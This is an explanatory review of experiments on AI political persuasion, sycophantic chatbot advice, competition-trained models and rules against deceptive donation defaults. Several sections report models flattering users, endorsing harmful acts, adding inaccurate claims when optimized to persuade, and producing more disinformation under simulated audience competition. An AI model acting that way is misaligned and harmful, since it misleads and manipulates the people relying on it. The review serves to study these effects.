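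The developers' ordinary training mattered more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. By comparison, the trend across all the models implies that using a hundred times as much computing power in the first stage of training would add about 3.2 points. The more persuasive version dates from the same month as the version OpenAI restored after a sycophantic update, but the experiment can't show whether flattery contributed to the gain. It suggests that a developer can make a model better at changing political opinions while training it for something else.

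### More claims, and more false ones

Each conversation used one of eight prompts. One told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and others described a strategy, such as telling stories. The most successful prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple prompt. Two strategies that researchers had developed for human persuaders did worse than the simple prompt: presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judgment.

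Prompts that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions.

The number of claims explains less of the reward model's effect. On the Llama models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point increase in persuasive effect. Either the reward model selected unusually persuasive claims or it selected for some other quality that the researchers did not count.

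A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 of the models' claims. It rated 81% of them accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But several of the things that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model to Llama 3.1 | +2.3 | −2.2 |
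| Training Llama 3.1 on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Using the March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, or about 26 among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average in the experiments of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation would therefore rise from about one to nearly seven.

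The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. But across all the conditions, the number of false claims had no clear association with persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that a model gets more of its claims wrong when it produces many of them quickly.

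If so, developers could remove the false claims without making the model less persuasive. But they would not know about the false claims if they measured only changes in opinion.

### Debaters and canvassers

The next round of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI against people who persuade others for sport or for a living. Participants discussed one of ten policy questions by text with either a person or an AI, without being told which. The models were commercial ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude. They used the facts-and-evidence strategy that had done best in the earlier study, without a reward model to choose their replies.

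The human side included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. They chose the policy questions, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers compared everyone against a control group that had chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
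|---|---|---|
| 132 crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them talk to the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. They then made about 50% more claims than before, and their effect rose to 9.7 points, but that increase could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

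The AI's lead vanished when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, it did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say rather than how well it says it. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which matters more.

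The experiment's rules may have exaggerated the AI's advantage. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and people could not start typing until their partner had replied. In a real campaign, staff could paste in prepared facts, and canvassers might do better face to face than by text.

Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A lasting change of nearly two points is still notable for a single conversation of about 14 minutes.

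### Campaign ads and the choice of model

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared conversations with AI to advocacy videos, which campaigns already use. In two experiments with 19,145 people, seven commercial models argued about immigration or the minimum wage. A conversation raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 points compared with a placebo video, while an advocacy video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the conversations had an effect of 13.6 points. The researchers' own minimum-wage video failed to load, so they used the effect of an ad from an earlier study, adjusted to 5.9 points for differences between the two groups of participants.

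Claude models were the most persuasive overall in both experiments. Grok, from xAI, was generally the least persuasive, though it still did better than the videos. The order is less certain in the second experiment, where the estimates for each model have wide margins of error.

In these experiments, the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best in the British study made no clear difference on average across the models. GPT-5 moved opinion by 11.0 points with this prompt, compared with 20.4 when simply told to persuade. The prompt seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly, with 20.3 points compared with 17.4. Similarly, in the tests of campaign ads, traits that predicted success in one election did not predict it in the next. A developer who wants to know what makes a new model persuasive probably has to test that model.

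Chen, Kalla and Le also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Opinions changed most in conversations where the AI urged the person to do something specific, such as calling a representative. Named sources and statistics were not associated with the change. But the researchers did not assign these strategies at random, and the AI may have been more likely to suggest a phone call to someone whose opinion was already changing.

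### Changing minds and getting signatures

Campaigns often need their supporters to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the welfare of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates. Compared with a conversation about a neutral subject, the persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

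The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. In the second experiment, the facts-and-evidence prompt was among the best of eight at raising support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign it. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects, but they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

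One reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. A reward model that predicts changes of opinion would favor replies that win over doubters. It could easily give a low score to a reply that gets a supporter to sign, because the supporter's opinion is already favorable and can't change much. An operator who wants action would have to collect data on action, just as an advertiser who wants sales can't rely on clicks.

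AI also raised more money than people did. In an experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude increased it by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. People also give up very little by signing a petition or donating up to £1, so these results may not extend to how they vote.

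### How the effects compare with those of tested ads

The average presidential ad in the Swayable archive raised support for a candidate by 0.8 points, and the average conversation in the British experiments moved opinion by 9.4. These figures can't be compared directly to show that AI is more than ten times as persuasive as an ad. The conversations lasted nine minutes and required people to respond, while an ad takes a minute or less. The ads tried to change votes in a presidential race, in which most people had already decided. The chatbots argued about hundreds of policies, many of which participants had probably thought little about. The studies also used different control groups and asked different questions.

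Comparisons on the same issues, with similar participants and questions, give much smaller ratios:

| AI conversation compared with | Effect of conversation (points) | Effect of alternative (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 200-word message by the same model, GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| A campaign video on immigration | 20.3 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| A campaign ad on the minimum wage | 13.6 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
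| A text conversation with an elite debater | 12.9 | 8.3 | 1.6 |

These ratios may depend on the experiment. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, a smaller study, found that interactive AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The conversations also took more of people's time than a message or video did.

The benefit of optimizing is easier to compare because it can be expressed as a share of the original effect. In the earlier example, picking the best of 20 presidential ads improved on the average ad by nearly 40%. The persuasion reward model increased the persuasive effect of the open models by about a third and of the commercial ones by 6%. So far, choosing an AI's replies by their predicted effect has worked about as well as ordinary message testing, or less well. Most of the difference in points comes from the issues and from holding people's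 attention for a whole conversation.

Campaign ads seem to lose about 99% of their survey effect in the field. Conversations might lose less, because people talking to a chatbot are at least paying attention to it. But every conversation in these studies took place in a paid survey, so the studies provide no estimate of how much effect conversations lose in the field.

### Persuasiveness and reach

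A message's total effect depends on how many people it reaches and how much it moves each of them. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin (2025) argues that researchers have paid too much attention to persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Tappin, who was also one of the lead researchers in the British experiments on AI persuasion, does not dismiss those results.

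Suppose a campaign gets 5,000 people to talk to its chatbot, which raises support among them by 10 percentage points. It also gets 500,000 people to watch an ad, which raises support among them by one point. The campaign gains 500 supporters from the chatbot and 5,000 from the ad. If a reward model made the chatbot a third more persuasive, the chatbot's total would rise to about 670. The campaign would gain more by getting another 2,000 people to talk to the original chatbot, which would bring the total to 700.

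This is a strong objection to predictions that a campaign could swing an election just by building a very persuasive bot. Few people will spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a campaign unless someone pays them. Still, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that some campaigns already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters.

The argument is less reassuring about general-purpose chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people already use every week, sometimes to ask about politics. Even without special training in persuasion, a popular chatbot with a slight slant that moved 50 million users by half a point would change 250,000 minds, far more than the campaign's bot in the example. Training for engagement could also increase a chatbot's influence by making people talk to it longer or more often, even if each conversation became no more persuasive.

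Distrust may limit how much language models persuade. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk with 2,144 Americans to correct a false belief each held about economic policy. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party made the correction 28% less effective. Most of the effect remained, so a warning alone offers little protection, and this one also made people less willing to believe a chatbot that was right.

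### Competing for a simulated audience

If reach matters so much, companies and campaigns have a reason to train models to win an audience, whether or not the audience changes its mind. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated competition for an audience. (Moloch, in the essay that inspired the title, stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.) Two small open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

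For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the model in two ways. The first, rejection fine-tuning, trained it to imitate whichever message the majority had preferred. The second, which they call text feedback, also trained it to predict the judges' comments by minimizing

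loss = −log P(winning message) − *λ* × Σ log P(comment of judge *i*)

where the sum covers all 20 judges and *λ*, which El and Zou set to 1, is the weight on predicting comments. A scalar reward shows only which message won, while the comments may show the model why.

The trained models then competed with the originals on 1,024 new items of each kind. GPT-4o graded the messages for five kinds of bad behavior. The abstract reports that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The underlying rates give a clearer picture:

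| Share of messages showing the behavior (%) | Qwen: original | Qwen: imitation | Qwen: with comments | Llama: original | Llama: imitation | Llama: with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
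| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The 188.6% increase in disinformation is Qwen's, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. Under the same training, Llama's disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% of posts. The "engagement boost" means simulated readers preferred the trained Qwen's post to the original's in 57.5% of contests, where 50% would be a tie. Two of the other headline claims combine results from different experiments. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama trained by imitation, but the 14.0% rise in deception comes from Llama trained with comments. The 4.9% gain in votes is also Llama's, while the increases in disinformation and populism reported beside it are Qwen's.

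Many of the changes are small enough to be chance. If each rate is based on 1,024 messages, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from about 9 sales pitches to 15. El and Zou got consistent results from three runs of the grader, but this only shows that the grading is repeatable. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much too large to be chance. Most of the other rates also rose, which is some evidence of a general tendency, although several of them describe the same messages, so they aren't independent.

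It is less clear that competition caused the increases. Simulated shoppers preferred the imitation-trained Qwen's pitches only 50.1% of the time, so it misrepresented more but gained almost no competitive advantage. Training a model on its own writing might make it less careful regardless of which messages the researchers choose. To check this, they could train another copy on randomly chosen messages and see whether its error rates also rise.

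The grader is probably good enough to detect a large change. When people checked 100 messages, they agreed with it on 88, though it missed four of ten cases of unsafe encouragement. The sample included only ten harmless messages for each behavior, too few to tell whether the grader wrongly flags 1% or 2% of harmless messages. Errors at that rate would matter for the absolute rates, since some behaviors are no more common than that. The same errors should affect messages from before and after training, so they would matter less for the increases.

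The label "disinformation" also covers fairly minor errors. One article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post put the number at 80. In a sales pitch, a model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. Both errors make the message more specific, which may be what the judges liked.

A simulated judge that sees only the two messages can't tell that such a detail is false. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might recognize the falsehood and penalize it. They repeated the experiment with judges described by age, education and income instead of biographies, and again found increases in most of the behaviors. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the particular descriptions used, but it doesn't test whether real readers would reward the same messages.

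The British persuasion experiments come closest to such a test, because their reward model learned from real people's changes of opinion. Using that reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points, so selection on human reactions can also favor messages with more errors. People may not be much better than simulated judges at noticing those errors. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, the number of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

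## What approving and persuasive models do to users

Most people use chatbots for advice or information rather than debate. They ask how to handle a quarrel or what a proposed law would do. Even though nobody has told the model to change their minds, it may influence them by taking their side or by how it presents the facts. Researchers have tested both possibilities in experiments on people.

### Advice that takes the user's side

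Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher. (The article writes "48% more", but its chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, so the figure seems to be in percentage points. The same probably goes for its headline figure of 49% across all the tests.)

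The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. The rates for advice and harmful acts count only answers that took a clear side. A typical model seems to have taken a clear side on 885 of 3,027 advice questions and 1,432 of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, so the models endorsed well under half of all the harmful acts.

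Another set of questions came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had ruled against the poster, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read an answer that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an endorsing or disapproving chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of endorsement compared with disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7:

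| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

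When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received endorsing answers apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Yet participants thought the endorsing answers were better and were more likely to return after receiving them. A developer who trains on ratings or selects models by how often users return would therefore favor the answers that made people less likely to apologize.

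In the second experiment, some participants were told that the answer came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted the source less, but its endorsement affected them just as much.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the gap came from endorsement making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral answer because readers often took one as approval. They measured intentions right after the conversation and did not check whether anyone later made up with the other person.

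### Tact and deference

Some tests of sycophancy may count good manners as deference. ELEPHANT, an earlier test by some of the same researchers, scores an answer as more sycophantic if it validates the user, is indirect or accepts the user's framing. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, argue that these features are also signs of receptiveness, or showing that you understand another person's view while remaining willing to disagree. Research on human conversation associates receptiveness with less conflict and more persuasion, so training a model to get low sycophancy scores on these tests might make it worse at talking to people who disagree with it.

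To test this, Isley and colleagues took Reddit comments that told posters they were in the wrong and had a language model rewrite them in more receptive language. The rewrites kept the same verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored much higher for sycophancy.

They then asked 200 people to compare original answers with receptive versions that reached the same verdict. Participants rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the poster was more likely to listen to them. Receptive versions of AI answers gained only 0.13 points, probably because the originals were already more receptive than the human comments. Even participants who thought the poster was in the wrong preferred the receptive versions. People can therefore like an answer for its tact, so a high rating does not prove that the answer flattered them.

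This objection is serious for tests that score tone, but it applies little to Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where the answers differed in their verdict. Isley and colleagues themselves describe those answers as sycophantic in substance. One experiment also varied tone separately, and a warm, humanlike tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

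The 51% figure for Reddit posts is more open to question because it depends on the forum's verdict being correct. Participants in Isley and colleagues' study excused the poster 27% of the time, even though they saw only cases where both the top Reddit comment and an AI had found the poster at fault. Some of the models' disagreement with Reddit may therefore be reasonable leniency.

Isley and colleagues prefer to measure deference by giving a model the same conflict twice, once as the user's own story and once as a neutral account about someone else:

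deference score = P(more blame in the neutral version) + ½ × P(equal blame in both)

A score of 0.5 means the model does not favor the person it is talking to. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while Llama 4 Scout, an open model, scored 0.56. This is good news about recent models, but it doesn't contradict the earlier results, because a model that excused everyone would also score 0.5 while still telling users they were right.

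Tact and deference are also hard to separate in practice. Instructing models to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54, much as training for warmth had made other models more likely to accept users' mistakes. The side effect nearly disappeared when the model wrote its answer first, then rephrased it without changing the verdict.

### Agreeable chatbots and political opinions

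*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied how a chatbot's agreement affects political opinions, in three experiments with 3,285 participants that covered four topics and four models. Some participants talked with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, and others with one instructed to challenge them.

Chatbots instructed to validate users made people's opinions more extreme and more certain than ordinary chatbots or a control condition did, according to Particle's *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*. People who talked with the validating chatbots also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Since ordinary chatbots had less effect, the instruction to validate seems to have mattered, not just the chance to discuss politics. The result therefore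 applies to everyday products only to the extent that they behave like the validating chatbots.

People enjoyed disagreeable chatbots less and were less keen to use them again. According to Particle's second-hand summary, these chatbots also did not make opinions less extreme. But in a much smaller study, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 16 of the 27 people who talked with a chatbot that always disagreed changed their opinion, compared with 9 of the 29 who talked with a balanced one. The experiments on deliberate persuasion also leave little doubt that a chatbot can change minds by arguing.

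The bigger obstacle may be that people don't want to use such a chatbot. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that people enjoyed the conversations because of the validation.

### Influence without an instruction to persuade

Chatbots also shift users' opinions without being told to agree or argue. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. The 65 proposals covered subjects such as taxes, voting rules, climate policy and chatbot regulation. A control group talked with the same models about travel.

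After about ten minutes, 44% of those who had discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On questions about American politics, the average person's answer moved by 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale. That figure overstates the models' influence, because people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. Movements in opposite directions also partly canceled out, leaving net shifts that were modest compared with those from models instructed to persuade.

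To judge whether this influence was good or bad, the researchers compared it with deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and then answers the original questions again. After people talked to a chatbot, their opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals, while the control group showed no such pattern. This is some evidence that the models were not pushing people toward views they would reject on reflection, although chatbots and deliberation could move opinion the same way for different reasons.

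A model's choice of emphasis can influence people even if everything it writes is true. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,912 Americans read accurate summaries of two events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some summaries came from Wikipedia and others from GPT-4o. Readers of GPT-4o's default summaries gave answers on related issues that were 0.10 points more liberal on a five-point scale than those of Wikipedia readers. When GPT-4o was told to write from a liberal viewpoint, the shift was 0.21 points, so the default summaries had about half the effect of deliberately slanted ones.

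Wikipedia may have its own slant, and two events are too few to measure a model's general influence. But readers would have trouble noticing an effect like this, because they were only reading about history and the summaries contained no errors.

Noticing a chatbot's bias may not help users much. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* describes an experiment on 299 Democrats and Republicans, some of whom talked with a chatbot that had a hidden political bias. About half of those people recognized the bias, and the chatbot influenced them as much as it did the rest. It expressed its bias through framing and did not use more persuasive techniques than a neutral chatbot.

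### Learning facts and correcting beliefs

Influence can also leave people better informed. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. About 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to research political issues in the run-up to the vote, and the share is probably higher now.

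In an experiment, 1,147 people researched subjects such as immigration and climate change, using either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less. The chatbot group finished in about 18 minutes, and the search engine group in about 20.

The best estimate is that chatbots and search worked about equally well, but the margin of error is wide. Research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 points, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. Luettgau and colleagues had defined differences of up to 0.05 as negligible, and they say the interval supports their conclusion because it covers that whole range. But the interval would have to fit inside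 the range to show that the difference is negligible.

In a further experiment on 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues found that instructing GPT-4o to be sycophantic or persuasive made no difference to what participants believed. This seems to conflict with Rathje and colleagues' results, but the measures differed. Luettgau and colleagues recorded a change in extremism only when someone crossed from one side of an issue to the other, so they would have missed anyone who became more extreme on the same side. They also averaged political opinions across participants, and if sycophancy pushes liberals left and conservatives right, the average may not move.

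Researching a subject also made people's opinions more progressive, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. This suggests that part of what looks like a model's political slant may come from the material people find when they look things up.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which dialogue with an AI model durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, with a follow-up after two months, and a 2026 paper by Costello and colleagues showing that models can also convince people to believe such theories. The benefit therefore depends on what the model argues for, and users may be poor judges of whether its claims are accurate. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, people's feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

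Chatbots can also reduce hostility between parties. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 Americans spent ten minutes asking GPT-4o about environmental policy while it played a typical member of the other party. Afterward, they guessed that party's opinions more accurately and felt 4.3 degrees warmer toward its members on a 0-to-100 scale. The increase in warmth was about twice the effect of seeing fewer hostile posts on X for a week.

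The 4.3 degrees is the change from before the conversation to after it, so some of it may reflect participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find. People who learned more about the other party's opinions also warmed more to that party, which suggests that the information mattered. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports another experiment, in which chatbots defied stereotypes by playing a member of the user's own party who disagreed with the user, or a member of the other party who agreed.

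These chatbots gave people a reason to think better of their opponents, which a chatbot that only agreed with users' complaints about the other party would not do.

### Private conversations and public messages

Many people see the same campaign ad, so opponents can answer it and journalists can check it. A chatbot writes a new text for each user, and usually nobody else reads it.

A chatbot's private agreement could make people overconfident because they may count each confirmation as new evidence. Suppose a user thinks a rumor has a 20% chance of being true, and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one. On that assumption, the user should double the odds each time the chatbot agrees, so five conversations raise them from 1:4 to 8:1, or a probability of 89%. But if the chatbot agrees with everyone, its five answers provide no evidence. United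 Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into false beliefs with a sycophantic AI. The argument is mathematical and did not involve real users.

A chatbot that agrees with everyone could divide a society without changing its average opinion, so the effect could be hard to see. Suppose half the public rates a policy at 40 out of 100 and the other half at 60. A slanted chatbot that moves everyone up by three points raises the average from 50 to 53, and polls would show the change. A chatbot that agrees with everyone might move the two halves to 37 and 63. The average stays at 50, but the gap between the two sides grows from 20 points to 26.

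*AI Pandering* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Grok adapt to users' politics, using simulated users who hinted at their views without stating them. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to users with different politics. Because the users were simulated, the study did not measure whether these responses make real users more divided.

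A chatbot also doesn't introduce users to people with opposing views. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, point out that a search engine shows a range of sources, while a chatbot by default gives one coherent answer that tends to follow the user's framing. In the deliberative polls, where people met others who disagreed with them, opinions moved closer together and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank. After conversations with chatbots, opinions on the same proposals spread out slightly, and the partisan gap did not shrink. However, the increase in spread was not clearly larger than in the control group (*p* = 0.07), and the polls involved different people and a much longer process. The comparison is not firm evidence that chatbots polarize people, but it suggests that talking to one is a poor substitute for meeting people who disagree.

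*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes research finding that people resist opposing views less when they come from a chatbot, because they see it as less biased and less intent on persuading them. This makes chatbots equally useful for correcting false beliefs and spreading them.

A false statement in a private conversation with a model may go unanswered, even if thousands of users receive some version of it, because the people who could rebut it may never see it. But since many people use the same model, researchers can find a consistent error or slant by questioning the model themselves. Adaptation to individual users is harder to find because researchers have to imitate many kinds of people, as in the study of ChatGPT and Grok.

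People's views could also converge because so many of them consult the same few models. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) cites an argument by the Financial Times' data editor that chatbots tend to move users toward mainstream and expert opinion. The results on political knowledge and deliberation partly support this, while Rathje and colleagues' results are evidence against it for chatbots that mainly validate their users. It is unknown which tendency is stronger in ordinary use, and this may change whenever a developer retrains its model.

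How much this matters also depends on what people use chatbots for. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' political messages in the conversations it analyzed. Many of these users were dealing with public services or official paperwork and may never have invited the model to confirm an opinion. But people seeking information could also be exposed to slanted summaries.

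The experiments on agreeable chatbots measured people's reactions right after brief conversations. The longest follow-up of political conversations with a chatbot ran for up to ten months. It tested models that were trying to persuade, and only about a seventh of the effect remained. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a six-month field experiment, notes that no study of that kind had adequately tested how ordinary use changes political attitudes. The effect of a single agreeable conversation may fade just as quickly, but daily use could renew it before then.

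## Which oversight of testing and targeting changed behaviour

Regulators have dealt with tested messages and web pages for much longer than with persuasive chatbots. They have punished companies for tricking people, made platforms publish the political ads they carry, and restricted targeting. Universities require researchers to submit experiments on people for ethical review. Showing that a rule changed anyone's behaviour is harder than documenting that it exists. The evidence is best where people lost money, because donations and refunds leave records, unlike changes of opinion.

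### Donation boxes checked in advance

In the summer of 2020, donors to several Republican campaigns on WinRed, the main Republican donation service, saw a small pre-checked box that made their donation repeat every month unless they unchecked it. During September and October, about half of the large campaigns changed the box to repeat the donation every week until the election.

In *Dark defaults*, Posner, Simonov and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of the weekly box by comparing eight campaigns that adopted it with eight that did not, using records of 14.8 million donations and archived copies of the campaigns' websites. The campaigns adopted the box at different times, which helped separate its effect from the usual rush of donations before an election. The share of donations that started a weekly series rose from 2.8% in the week before the change to 10.1% in the week after. The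 box brought in an estimated $43.5 million, or 10.6% of everything these campaigns received after adding it.

Some of these donors clearly did not mean to give every week. The box increased refunds of weekly donations but not of other donations. It had a larger effect on small donors, while people who had previously started a weekly series learned to uncheck it. In a pilot experiment, about half of the people shown a similar box did not notice that it had made them buy something. But the extra refunds came to only $2.9 million, about 7% of the extra donations. The other donors may have been content to give, or may never have noticed. The researchers did not ask them.

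A campaign that tested its donation page and counted only the money raised would have kept the checked box. Subtracting the refunds would not have changed the decision, since the campaigns still gained about $40 million. (The study doesn't show whether any of them ran such a test.)

Press reports used a much larger figure. Mediaite's *FEC Recommends Ban on Shady Fundraising Tactic Used by Trump* reports that Trump's campaign refunded $122.7 million, or 10.7% of its donations through WinRed, while Biden's refunded 2.2% of its donations through ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent. The boxes can't account for all of this money, because campaigns also give refunds for other reasons, such as donations above the legal limit. But Posner and colleagues' estimate covers only the weekly box, not any refunds caused by the monthly one.

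EFF's *Deceptive Checkboxes Should Not Open Our Checkbooks* (2021) compared the donation pages of the two parties' congressional committees and found that both used prechecked boxes for monthly donations, though the Democratic page's text was larger and much clearer.

In 2021 the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, had three Republican and three Democratic members and often deadlocked. But all six voted to ask Congress to ban prechecked recurring donation boxes and require donors' "affirmative consent", The Hill's *FEC calls for ban on default recurring donation boxes* reports. WinRed and ActBlue both still allowed the boxes at that time, according to the Washington Examiner's *FEC wants prechecked ‘recurring donations’ banned after Trump use*.

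Congress did not act, even after the commission repeated its request. Individual complaints also had little effect. The FEC scores complaints to decide which ones deserve its resources, and its staff used the scores to recommend dismissing a donor's complaint against WinRed. The company had replied that it dealt with the donor's concerns promptly and gave refunds it did not legally owe.

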